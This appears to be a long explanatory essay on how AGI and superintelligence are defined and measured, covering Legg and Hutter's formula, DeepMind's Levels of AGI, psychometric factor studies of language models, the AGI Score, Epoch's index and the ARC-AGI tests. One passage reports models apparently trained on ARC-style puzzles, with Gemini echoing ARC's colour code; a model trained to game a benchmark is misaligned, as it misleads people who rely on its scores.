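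The reply works when one agent is better at almost everything, like a program that learns compared with one that acts at random. It is much less convincing when comparing people with present-day AI systems. These systems are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so the ranking may well depend on how the tasks are weighted.

Other critics object to the preference for simple environments itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes tying intelligence to good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for giving simpler environments more weight. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth, so nobody would want to ride in a car it was driving. Google's self-driving system would drive better, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated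 to driving.

### A definition that nobody can calculate

Even if everyone agreed on a reference machine, nobody could calculate the score, because no program can compute K in general. Suppose you have found a 50-bit program that describes an environment. To be sure it is the shortest, you have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those will still be running after a year, and there is no general method for determining whether they will eventually produce the right output. So you can show that K is at most 50, but you may never learn its exact value.

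Legg and Hutter accept this and argue that a definition does not also have to serve as a test. They compare intelligence with randomness. By the standard mathematical definition, a sequence is random if it contains no pattern. Nobody can check for every possible pattern, so in practice people run a set of statistical tests. If randomness were defined as passing those tests, someone could design a sequence that has a regular pattern but passes them all, and it would count as random. They say it is better to keep the strict definition and improve the tests.

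They also sketch a possible test. A computer would generate a large number of environments at random, run the agent in each, and give more weight to environments with shorter programs. The test could replace K with a measure that also counts running time, such as Levin complexity, which an existing test with letter sequences is based on. Legg and Veness (2011) took up the task in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* and warned that building a practical test from the formula "is not straightforward".

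In principle, researchers could run such a comparison with people by having a volunteer play thousands of short computer-generated games, most of them meaningless. A machine that won would have shown that it was better at those games, but people who ask whether AI will be smarter than humans by 2100 usually want to know about medicine, business, science and war. Researchers could restrict the formula to tasks that people care about, but they would then have to list those tasks and decide how much each one counts.

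### Levels of AGI

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), a Google DeepMind group that included Legg, took this more practical route in *Position*. They proposed a scale called "Levels of AGI" that rates a system on its performance compared with people and on its generality, meaning whether it performs that well on a narrow set of tasks or across a wide range.

| Level | Performance needed on most tasks |
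|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled human or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least as good as 50% of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least as good as 90% of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least as good as 99% of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than all humans |

The word "skilled" limits the comparison on each task to adults who have the relevant skill, so a machine's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. A machine that translated Finnish poetry better than 40% of Finnish translators would fall short of level 2, even though it would be far better at the task than a typical adult, who cannot read Finnish.

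The scale covers only non-physical tasks, but it requires a machine to be able to learn new skills and to know when to ask for help. How the machine gets its results does not matter, nor does whether anyone uses it. A system that could do an accountant's work counts as able to do it even if the law reserves the job for humans. Under these rules, Morris and colleagues rated the leading chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging AGI". The chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple programming but not at most other tasks, including mathematics. The rating for mathematics is now badly out of date.

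Morris and colleagues thought most older ideas of AGI matched level 2 of their scale, while OpenAI's definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, was closer to level 4. Two people who disagree about whether AGI exists may therefore agree completely about what a system can do.

Parts of this comparison are easy to run. Examiners can give the same text to a machine and to 200 translators, then have experts mark the translations without knowing who produced them. The full comparison would need an agreed list of tasks, which Morris and colleagues did not supply. They wrote that classifying systems unambiguously would require a standard benchmark, which did not yet exist.

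Without that list, "most tasks" can mean almost anything. A machine that is good only at writing will do well if the list divides writing into ten tasks (letters, reports, speeches and so on) and treats running a shop as one, and badly if the list does the reverse. Legg and Hutter faced the same difficulty in choosing a reference machine, but here the choice is how to divide up human work.

The top levels are also harder to check than the lower ones. In a sample of 100 translators, the 99% mark depends on one or two people. Checking Level 5 requires finding the best person in the world at each task. That is possible in chess, which has international ratings, but there is no world ranking for tasks such as calming angry customers.

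Critics have raised other objections to the scale. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that the link between percentiles and levels needs more detail and that no fixed procedure governs changes to the levels or the benchmarks. Whoever maintains the scale could therefore revise it just when much depends on the result. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object that the scale treats generality as all or nothing. Their own scale, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), has several grades of generality, one of which requires success in a majority of areas of human mental work. The AI researcher François Chollet makes the more basic objection that a high score may reflect practice rather than intelligence.

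*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (Chojecki, 2025) specifies much more in advance. It fixes the tasks, how to score them, how to count costs, and how much to vary websites and other software so that a system cannot rely on memorised steps. Each family must contain at least five tasks. A scheme like this could settle a bet, but Chojecki has so far illustrated it only with synthetic experiments, and someone still has to choose the tasks.

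### Superintelligence as beating an organised group

Legg and Hutter also co-wrote Google DeepMind's most detailed account of superintelligence, *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). It uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the level of the median human on most mental tasks. It equates this with level 2 of the earlier scale, although level 2 compares machines with skilled adults, which is a higher standard. It uses "ASI", artificial superintelligence, for a system that outperforms large groups of human experts at virtually everything people do.

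They make this concrete with an imaginary contest between an ASI and tens of thousands of experts, about as many as work in a whole specialised research field or a large corporation. The experts coordinate well and spend ten years on a single problem, using the technology and knowledge of 2010. An ASI would reliably do better in at most about a tenth of the time. If the problem were to find a new kind of antibiotic, for example, the ASI would have a year to beat 20,000 chemists, biologists and doctors who had been given a decade.

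This sets the bar much higher than Bostrom's 1998 definition, and it also specifies the time allowed and the tools.

The date of the technology matters because people become more capable as their tools improve. A biologist with a modern computer can do things that no biologist could do in 1950, so the standard of beating "humans" keeps rising unless it specifies which technology they may use. Genewein and colleagues give the extreme case: if the humans may use any technology, they could first build an ASI and then have it solve the problem, and no machine could ever clearly beat them. Experts limited to the technology of 2010 could not build an ASI within ten years. A forecast about 2100 also needs a rule about which technology the humans may use.

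Genewein and colleagues considered another definition, which they call "human obsolescence". Under it, a system is an ASI if it does virtually as well alone as it does together with a large group of people. A pocket calculator already meets this standard for multiplication, since a mathematician's help would not improve its answers. An ASI would have to meet it for nearly all mental work. They rejected the definition partly because it may be much harder to meet, as people may still improve a very capable AI's work long after the AI has overtaken unaided humans. They also thought it could wrongly suggest that people would no longer be needed. Even if people could no longer improve a machine's work, they would still have to direct it towards results they find useful.

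The rejected definition would be easier to test, at least on a small scale. A hospital could use today's doctors and tools to compare the diagnoses an AI system makes alone with those it makes with a team of doctors. A comparison with the experts of 2010 is impossible, because nobody can hire tens of thousands of people for ten years and experts cannot forget what they have learned since 2010. Genewein and colleagues admit that their definition would lead to "completely impractical benchmarks".

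A partial substitute would be to take a problem that a large research field worked on from 2010 to 2020 and see whether a machine gets further in a year than the field did in that decade. The machine's makers would have to train it only on text from before 2010, so that it hadn't read the field's later papers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested a similar test, quoted by Genewein and colleagues, of whether an AI with only the information Einstein had in the early 1900s could come up with general relativity. But a test like this covers one problem at a time, and the definition requires success at virtually all of them.

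The requirement to finish in a tenth of the time could also make a machine fail the contest for reasons unrelated to intelligence. Genewein and colleagues note elsewhere that experiments on living things cannot be sped up unless a computer can simulate them accurately. A machine might think of a new antibiotic within an hour and still need years of trials to test it.

### Why AI might not stall near human level

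Human level is a convenient reference point on all these scales, but progress won't necessarily stop there. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if groups of AI systems count as well as single ones.

Their reasons start with the advantages of running on a computer. An AI system can read several books in seconds, and faster hardware can speed up its thinking. Its working memory can grow far beyond a person's. People can copy it exactly, so training one good AI programmer can produce a million of them. The copies can also share what they learn much faster than people can teach one another. A human brain stays the same size, but more computing power increases all these advantages.

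A group of AI systems might become superhuman even if no single system ever gets much beyond human level, because the systems could divide up work as companies and research fields do. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing per dollar rises by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware rises by a factor of about 2.5, and better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to about a third. Together these increase "effective compute" by a factor of 11.25 per year, which they round down to ten. If that continued, a developer that could run a thousand human-level systems this year could run a million of the same systems in three years.

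The trend may not continue. Money, electricity or good training data could run short, research could become harder, or governments could intervene. Genewein and colleagues leave open how large each obstacle would be. Their argument also depends on how much a group can do that its members cannot do alone. A thousand average programmers can test far more software than one excellent programmer, but a thousand average chess players voting on each move would probably still lose to the world champion. Genewein and colleagues say nobody yet knows which kind of task is more common in research and development.

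## Whether mental abilities add up to one score

Comparing machines with people across many tasks requires a list of tasks, and Morris and colleagues did not provide one for their levels of AGI. Psychologists have worked on such a list for people for more than a century, and some AI researchers have borrowed it. These researchers treat human-level intelligence as a profile of separate abilities, such as memory, reasoning and speed, and test machines on each one much as a psychologist tests a person.

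### The general factor in people

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. A pupil with a large vocabulary, for example, is likely to be above average at arithmetic and picture puzzles too. Strong performers on one test could easily have been weaker on others, since practising one skill leaves less time for the rest. Spearman explained the correlation by proposing a single hidden quantity, general intelligence or *g*, that affects every score.

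Factor analysis is a method of looking for such hidden quantities. It starts with the correlation between each pair of tests. A correlation of 1 means results on one test predict results on the other perfectly, 0 means they don't help predict them, and a negative correlation means people who are good at one tend to be bad at the other. Suppose that vocabulary, reading and history scores correlate strongly with one another, that maze and jigsaw scores do too, and that the correlations between the two groups are weaker but still positive. A verbal factor, a spatial factor and a general factor that affects both would produce that pattern.

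A related method, principal component analysis, combines all the scores into the one weighted total that best captures the differences between test-takers. Researchers then report the share of the variance (the spread in the scores) that this total captures. For K tests where every pair has the same positive correlation r, the share is (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K. Ten tests with correlations of 0.4 would give 4.6/10, or 46%, compared with 10% if the tests were unrelated. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that the usual figure in people is 40% to 60%.

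*g* could account for a large share of the variation in test scores without being a single thing in the brain. In one rival theory, every test draws on many small mental processes, and scores correlate because different tests use some of the same ones. In another, abilities help each other grow, as when a child who reads well learns more from a maths textbook. Whatever causes it, *g* is a useful summary of scores. Krakauer notes that it predicts school results, job performance and health, and that values of *g* from quite different sets of tests correlate at more than 0.95.

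The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model arranges mental abilities on three levels. The top level is *g*. The middle level contains broad abilities, such as fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The bottom level contains narrow abilities, such as induction, the skill of working out a rule from examples. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) describes a version with 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones. Almost all the major IQ tests that psychologists give in person now follow the model.

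### Ten abilities at 10% each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adapted this model for machines. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. It treats people as the only existing example of general intelligence, though Yann LeCun and his co-authors deny that people are general at all. The paper leaves out physical abilities such as movement and touch and sorts the rest into ten groups, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score".

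| Ability | Examples of the tests | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Top marks in advanced US school exams, such as physics or history | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Count the letters in a word, answer questions about a manual, write an essay | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Problems from arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Complete a pattern, plan a trip, discover a hidden sorting rule | 0% | 7% |
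| Working memory | Reorder a short list, answer questions about a film just shown | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story, a face or a phone number two days later | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil in one minute, avoid inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the odd one out, rotate shapes, draw a diagram | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech, repeat a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
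| Speed | Read, calculate and react as fast as a well-educated adult | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tests have a pass mark. For example, an essay must score at least 4 out of 6 on the scale of a US graduate admissions test. Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks and give examples rather than fixing one set of questions, so that testers can reword a question to check whether a model has memorised the answer. However, two testers may then give the same model different scores.

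The zero for long-term memory storage comes from tests in which a model is given something new, such as a limerick, a 3,000-word story or the hobbies of several invented people. After 48 hours' worth of other experience, the tester asks about it in a new session, with tools such as internet search switched off. Neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 could recall the material to any useful degree. Developers work around this by putting everything a model might need into the text it reads at the start of a task. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as using working memory to make up for missing storage, and say that it takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that last days or weeks.

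How serious the zero is depends partly on the test conditions. A person who writes down a phone number and looks it up two days later has not remembered it, but can still make the call. Testers have to decide whether to give marks to a model that consults saved notes. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* includes the memory conditions among several choices the definition leaves open, along with how to adapt human tests and how to combine the scores. However, it credits the definition with taking its list of abilities from a theory that AI developers cannot revise.

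The scores are also old. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model*, from November, used the 2025 scores. The 57% score is for a model that several newer ones have overtaken, so it doesn't show how close today's AI is to human level.

### Why the scale stops at human level

Even an up-to-date AGI Score could not show that a machine was smarter than people, because no ability can earn more than 10%. Part of the reasoning score, for example, comes from Raven's matrices, a test of completing grids of patterns. A model that scores below the human median gets nothing, one between the median and the 90th percentile gets half marks, and one at or above the 90th percentile gets full marks, even if it beats every person alive. Hendrycks and colleagues designed the score this way because they wanted to measure human level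 and nothing beyond it.

A machine could be three times as good as a well-educated adult at nine of the ten abilities and score zero on the tenth, long-term memory storage. The capped scale would give it 9 × 10% + 0%, or 90% of human level. An average without the cap would give it (9 × 3 + 0)/10, or 2.7 times human level. The capped score suits an employer who wants to know whether the machine has every ability a person has, and the uncapped average suits someone who will give it only the work it is good at. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can mislead, using the similar example of a 90% score with no memory storage, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability.

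The 2.7 also depends on "three times as good" having a meaning. It has one for reading speed, which is measured in words per minute, but reasoning has no such unit. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI capability has steps of equal size, as degrees Celsius do. Without equal steps, it makes little sense to say that one machine is three times as good as another.

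Another way of combining the scores gives more weight to weaknesses. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that an ordinary average lets strengths hide a complete failure, although the weakest part of a mind or an engine can hold back the whole. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, is zero if any score is zero, so the imaginary machine would score zero. Fourati averages the results from a range of means, from lenient to strict. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7%, and GPT-5's from 58% (one point above the current figure) to 24%.

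The stricter scores depend heavily on how one treats a zero. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a millionth, which gives GPT-5 a score of 16%. Using a ten-thousandth instead would have given about 25%, though both substitutes represent a model that remembers practically nothing. The method is more informative about how much an improvement would matter. Raising GPT-5's memory storage from 0% to 30% of the human standard would add only three points to its ordinary average but lift its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%.

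GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities and higher on seven, so no set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead. The weights do matter when comparing the imaginary machine with the adult, because in an uncapped average the machine wins unless memory storage counts for more than two-thirds of the total. Without agreed weights, we can call one side smarter only if it is at least as good at everything and better at something. Leike and Hutter proved that no agent has such an advantage over another across all computable environments, but such an advantage is possible on a list of ten abilities.

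### Whether AI abilities rise and fall together

The weights would matter less if a model that was good at one thing was reliably good at the rest. Researchers test whether this is true by applying the psychologists' methods to language models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test.

The studies found different numbers of factors. Burnell and colleagues (*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, 2023) found three: comprehension, reasoning and language modelling. Ilić and Gignac (*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, 2023) found a strong general factor and a smaller one for specialised knowledge, reading and writing. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, 2026) found a single general factor in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks, and Krakauer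 found one in a smaller set.

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Share of variance for the largest factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | Tasks from one collection, HELM | 33% (of the variance that tasks share) |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |

These percentages are not directly comparable, because a shorter list of tests produces a larger share. Five unrelated tests would give 20%. The models still look more uniform than people after allowing for this. By the formula above, Krakauer's 90% implies an average correlation of about 0.88 between benchmarks, while a share of 40% to 60% on ten human tests implies about 0.33 to 0.56. Sha and Zhao (2026) reached a similar conclusion using a different method, calculating that the six scores on a well-known leaderboard carry about as much information as two independent scores.

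The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. The *ADELE technical blog*, which describes a method of evaluating AI, says that factor analysis needs tests that cover most aspects of intelligence. Psychologists took decades to assemble such a set for people, and machines may need a different one. If a study uses only written exams, no factor for long-term memory can emerge, however badly models do at it.

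The general factor may also be weakening. Krakauer split the models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period. The largest component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% among seven from the following six months, and 64% among four released after that, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are far too few to establish a trend. Saturation might also explain some of the fall, because once every model scores about 95% on a test, the remaining differences are small and partly due to chance.

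### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, went further and gave each model a single number. They work at Google DeepMind and at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Benchmarks saturate so quickly that an old model and a new one have often never taken the same test. Exam boards face a similar problem when students sit different papers, and Ho and colleagues adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory:

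predicted score = σ(α × (C − D))

- **C** is the capability of the model.
- **D** is the difficulty of the benchmark.
- **α** (alpha) is the slope, which controls how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones.
- **σ** (sigma) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

In the paper, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has one of 2.65. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 1, the formula predicts scores of 40% for GPT-4 and 66% for GPT-5. With a slope of 4, it predicts 17% and 93%. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairings. Models tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two, so the method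 can place models on one scale even if they share no benchmark.

One number per model predicts benchmark scores well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, it accounts for 81% of the variation on average. Ho and colleagues say that capability is not really a single number, and the prediction errors show some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one with images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

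Epoch AI publishes an updated version, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which now draws on 41 benchmarks. Its scale sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, scores about 155. Unlike the AGI Score, the index has no maximum, so it can keep rising after machines pass people. But it includes no human scores, so a score of 155 does not show whether a model is above or below human level.

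Adding people to the scale would not be simple. Under the formula, a test-taker with a higher capability has a higher predicted score on every benchmark. That is roughly true of GPT-5 and GPT-4 but not of GPT-5 and people, judging by the small human groups that Haznitrama and colleagues tested. GPT-5 beat these groups on text pattern puzzles, 54% to 43%, but scored 0.63 out of 1 on a memory task with pictures, where people averaged about 0.9. A single capability figure for people would have to be below GPT-5's to fit the first result and above it to fit the second.

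### What the common factor may reflect

In a school with pupils aged 5 to 15, spelling ability and shoe size would correlate strongly, because older pupils spell better and have bigger feet. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people with others of the same age. Studies of AI often mix small, older models with large, recent ones, which are better at nearly everything. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between different benchmarks' rankings of models, but warns that a wide range of release dates pushes such figures up.

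Release dates cannot be the whole explanation, since Krakauer found a very strong general factor among models from a single year. But models released in the same year still differ greatly in size, and in Burnell and colleagues' study, the largest factor correlated at 0.70 with the logarithm of model size. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that size explained only 25% of the differences in Ilić and Gignac's general factor, so other things must contribute too.

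Shared training data is a likely reason why language models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Most models learn from overlapping collections of internet text, so they may acquire the same mix of skills without having a single ability behind them. Developers also know the main benchmarks and work to raise their models' scores on all of them. People can practise for an IQ test, but they aren't redesigned between tests as models are.

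In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI gives two explanations for why models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on each of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

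Burnham found a small piece of evidence for the contingent world. In his analysis, the largest component captured about half the variance, and a second was on the border of statistical significance. Models that score high on the second component are good at using a computer to carry out tasks but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. He called it "Claudiness" because the top five were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and this did not make its models exceptional at mathematics. A better test would be a new benchmark for some unusual skill that no developer had trained for. If scores on it still followed the general factor, that would favour the deep explanation. This test is difficult for outsiders to set up because they do not know what developers trained for.

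The answer affects forecasts about 2100. If one ability explains the scores, a machine that overtakes people in science will probably soon overtake them at most other mental work. If developers have to improve each ability separately, a machine could be far ahead in science for decades and still be worse than people at some other mental task, because nobody had found a way or a reason to improve it.

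### Human tests taken by machines

All these comparisons assume that a test measures the same thing in a machine as in a person. A test is reliable if repeating it gives similar results, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that a test can be reliable without being valid. Bathroom scales that show the same figure every morning are reliable, but they are not a valid measure of height. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) adds a third requirement, measurement invariance, which means the test works the same way for everyone who takes it.

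A low score on the memory task that gave GPT-5 trouble points to a different weakness in a model than in a person. The player opens boxes one at a time to find hidden tokens and should not reopen a box without a reason. Eleven people scored 0.90 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them. The models always had the record, because they retain nothing between turns. Several of them still scored close to zero on the harder picture version, while GPT-5 rose from 0.63 to 0.99 when text accompanied the pictures. The hard part for people was therefore remembering their moves, whereas the models had trouble using information in front of them.

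Questionnaires fail more severely. *GYROval* (2026) describes research by Meyer and colleagues, who gave 29 questionnaires to 56 models. Questionnaires often ask about a trait in both directions, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agree with one statement usually disagree with the other, and their two sets of answers had correlations of −0.69 to −0.82. In the models the correlations were positive, from 0.61 to 0.81, which suggests that models tended to agree with both statements or reject both. Habits of answering explained 81% to 90% of the variance in the models' responses, compared with 9% to 16% in people's. Tests of ability are less exposed to this problem because a habit of agreeing does not produce correct answers.

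Hendrycks and colleagues partly answer this by accepting that a test may lose its wider meaning when a machine takes it. In people, Raven's matrices predict performance on many other mental tests, but this may not hold for machines, so they treat the matrices only as a test of finding rules in patterns. For the same reason, they give all ten abilities equal weight. Many of the tests need little defence when read this narrowly. For example, a machine that cannot repeat a phone number after two days lacks that specific ability, whatever the reason.

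Wider conclusions need evidence that the score predicts something beyond the tests. Ho and colleagues checked their capability scores against a separate measure, the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long those tasks take people. The scores explained 85% of the variation in this measure (on a logarithmic scale), while the individual benchmarks the researchers could check explained a median of 62%. This is good evidence that the single number reflects more than skill at particular exams. However, it concerns differences between models, so it does not show that a model and a person with equal test results would do equally well at work.

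Ilić and Gignac prefer to say that their general factor measures achievement rather than intelligence. A vocabulary test gives some idea of how well a person learns, because people who grow up speaking the same language hear broadly similar amounts of it. A language model has read more than anyone could in a lifetime, so its vocabulary is very little evidence of how quickly it would learn something new.

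## Intelligence as the ability to learn new tasks

Some researchers think that test scores measure skill, which is a product of intelligence, rather than intelligence itself. In their view, the smarter of two systems is the one that needs less experience to master a new task. François Chollet gave the best-known definition of intelligence in this sense, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, runs tests and competitions based on it.

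### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet argued that developers can raise a system's skill at any one task as far as they like by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. He defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to its built-in knowledge, its experience and the difficulty of generalising.

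- **Scope** is the range of tasks under consideration. Chollet chose tasks that matter to people, and rejected Legg and Hutter's attempt to put all agents on one absolute scale.
- **Priors** are whatever the system knows before it starts, whether evolution or a programmer put it there.
- **Experience** is what the system learns from in practice. Only relevant information that is new to the system counts, so replaying the same game a thousand times adds little.
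- **Generalisation difficulty** is how far the situations in the test differ from those in practice.

Leaving out some weights, each task adds this amount to the system's score:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Suppose two learners reach the same chess rating, one after 100 games and the other after 1,000,000. Under Chollet's definition, the first scores 10,000 times as high if neither knew anything useful beforehand and every game counts as one unit of experience. If programmers had given the first learner chess knowledge worth 999,900 games, the two would tie. Eddy Keming Chen and his co-authors, who argue that AI has reached human level, instead treat a fast learner and a slow one as equals once they play equally well.

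Chollet measured these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, so nobody can calculate his score exactly, and the same is true of Legg and Hutter's. A practical test can still limit the prior knowledge it draws on. Chollet proposed using only knowledge that people are born with, and took his list from a theory in developmental psychology called Core Knowledge. The list includes small numbers, simple geometry such as inside and outside, and the ideas that objects do not vanish or pass through one another and that some things pursue goals. It excludes words, arrows and chess because people have to learn them.

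Chollet did not present this as the one true definition. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that learning efficiency covers everything people mean by intelligence, but accepts it as one sign of intelligence. Joseph Chen, in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), prefers a definition based on predicting the future and benefiting from the predictions.

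### An ARC puzzle

Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30 by 30 cells. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, an input and an output. The solver has to work out the rule that turns one into the other, then apply it to a new input. A simple puzzle in this style might go as follows:

1. The first input has a closed green ring on a black background. The output is the same, except that the inside of the ring is yellow. The solver might guess that the rule is to put yellow inside every ring.
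2. The second input has two green rings, one of them with a gap. In the output, only the closed ring has a yellow inside, so gaps matter.
3. The third input has a closed green ring and a closed red one. Only the green ring has a yellow inside in the output, so colour matters too.
4. The new input has five rings of different sizes and colours. The solver draws the whole output grid, putting yellow inside the closed green rings and nowhere else.

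The solver needs to understand inside and outside but needs no vocabulary or school mathematics. The next puzzle has a different rule, so remembering this answer does not help.

### Three versions of the test

The ARC Prize Foundation has made the test harder twice. Most of the figures below come from its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The early AI scores for the second version come from ARC Prize (2025).

| Version | Task | Human results | Early AI scores | Later AI scores |
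|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Grid puzzles | About 30 seconds per puzzle | 20% (2020 competition) | 55.5% (2024 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Grid puzzles with several steps or rules | About 5 minutes per puzzle; at least two people solved each one | 0% for plain language models, under 10% for reasoning models | 24% (2025 competition) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Games without instructions | Median attempt of 7.4 minutes; at least 2 of 10 people finished each game | 0.1% to 0.5% | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the set-up (September 2026) |

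According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), developers scaled up language models more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and early 2024, but the best score on ARC-AGI-1 rose only to about 34%. Progress came from systems that did extra computation on each puzzle. Some competition teams used test-time training, which adjusts a model's parameters using the puzzle's own examples before it answers. Then OpenAI's reasoning models, o1 and o3, did much better than plain language models. The ARC Prize Foundation concluded that plain models could only retrieve and blend patterns from their training data, and that reasoning models were the first to show some ability to handle new tasks. As of March 2026, the newest plain models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1.

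*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2. But the big companies' models improved so much on both sets of grid puzzles that the ARC Prize Foundation suspected they had been trained on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent millions of such puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful attempts. The puzzles reach a model as rows of numbers, and the testers had not told Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think which test it was taking or which number stood for which colour. It still referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", which matches ARC's colour code. Gemini had evidently been trained on ARC material, though this does not show how much that raised its score.

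ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid and has up to five keys, an undo button and sometimes a pointer. Nobody explains the rules or even the goal, so the player has to try things and watch what happens. The foundation publishes 25 of the games and keeps 110 harder ones private. The private games mostly work differently from the public ones, so practising on the public set should help less.

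The score depends on how many actions a player needs to finish each level:

level score = (human actions / machine's actions)²

If a person needs 10 actions to finish a level and the machine needs 20, the machine gets 25%. If it needs 100, it would get 1%. Credit for beating people is capped, and later levels count for more. In practice, the testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it finishes scores at least about 4%. The scores below 1% at launch therefore mean that the models failed to finish most levels, not just that they used too many actions.

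The foundation tested each game on ten members of the public and kept it if at least two finished it, so its statement that people can solve 100% of the games does not mean that everyone can. The human baseline for each level is roughly the median among the people who completed it. A typical member of the public would score below 100%, so a machine that reaches the baseline does better than most people would.

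### GPT-6 Astra's result

For some months, newer models hardly improved on the launch scores. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The difference comes from the harness, the software around a model that controls what it can use and remember. With the standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it selected to carry forward from turn to turn. The other harness, the "Provider Adapter", also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between turns and condensed long histories. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average.

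The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises OpenAI for declaring the AGI era based on the higher score. The standard harness is fairer for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* explains that ARC also wanted a simple harness because it makes a model's shortcomings easier to see. But people keep their train of thought from one move to the next, so the 99.9% score is better for comparing a machine with people. It also cost less to obtain, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

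Astra still cost much more than people. The $19,000 covers 55 games, or about $340 each, whereas the human players received about $13 per game they attempted, plus $5 per game they finished.

ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people even after it could finish the games, but it now accepts that Astra has passed human level on this measure. It does not call Astra AGI, which it defines as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. Its reasons are that the games, unlike most of life, are small, have definite goals, and always respond to the same action in the same way. ARC Prize had already said at launch that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it is not changing its standard in response to Astra.

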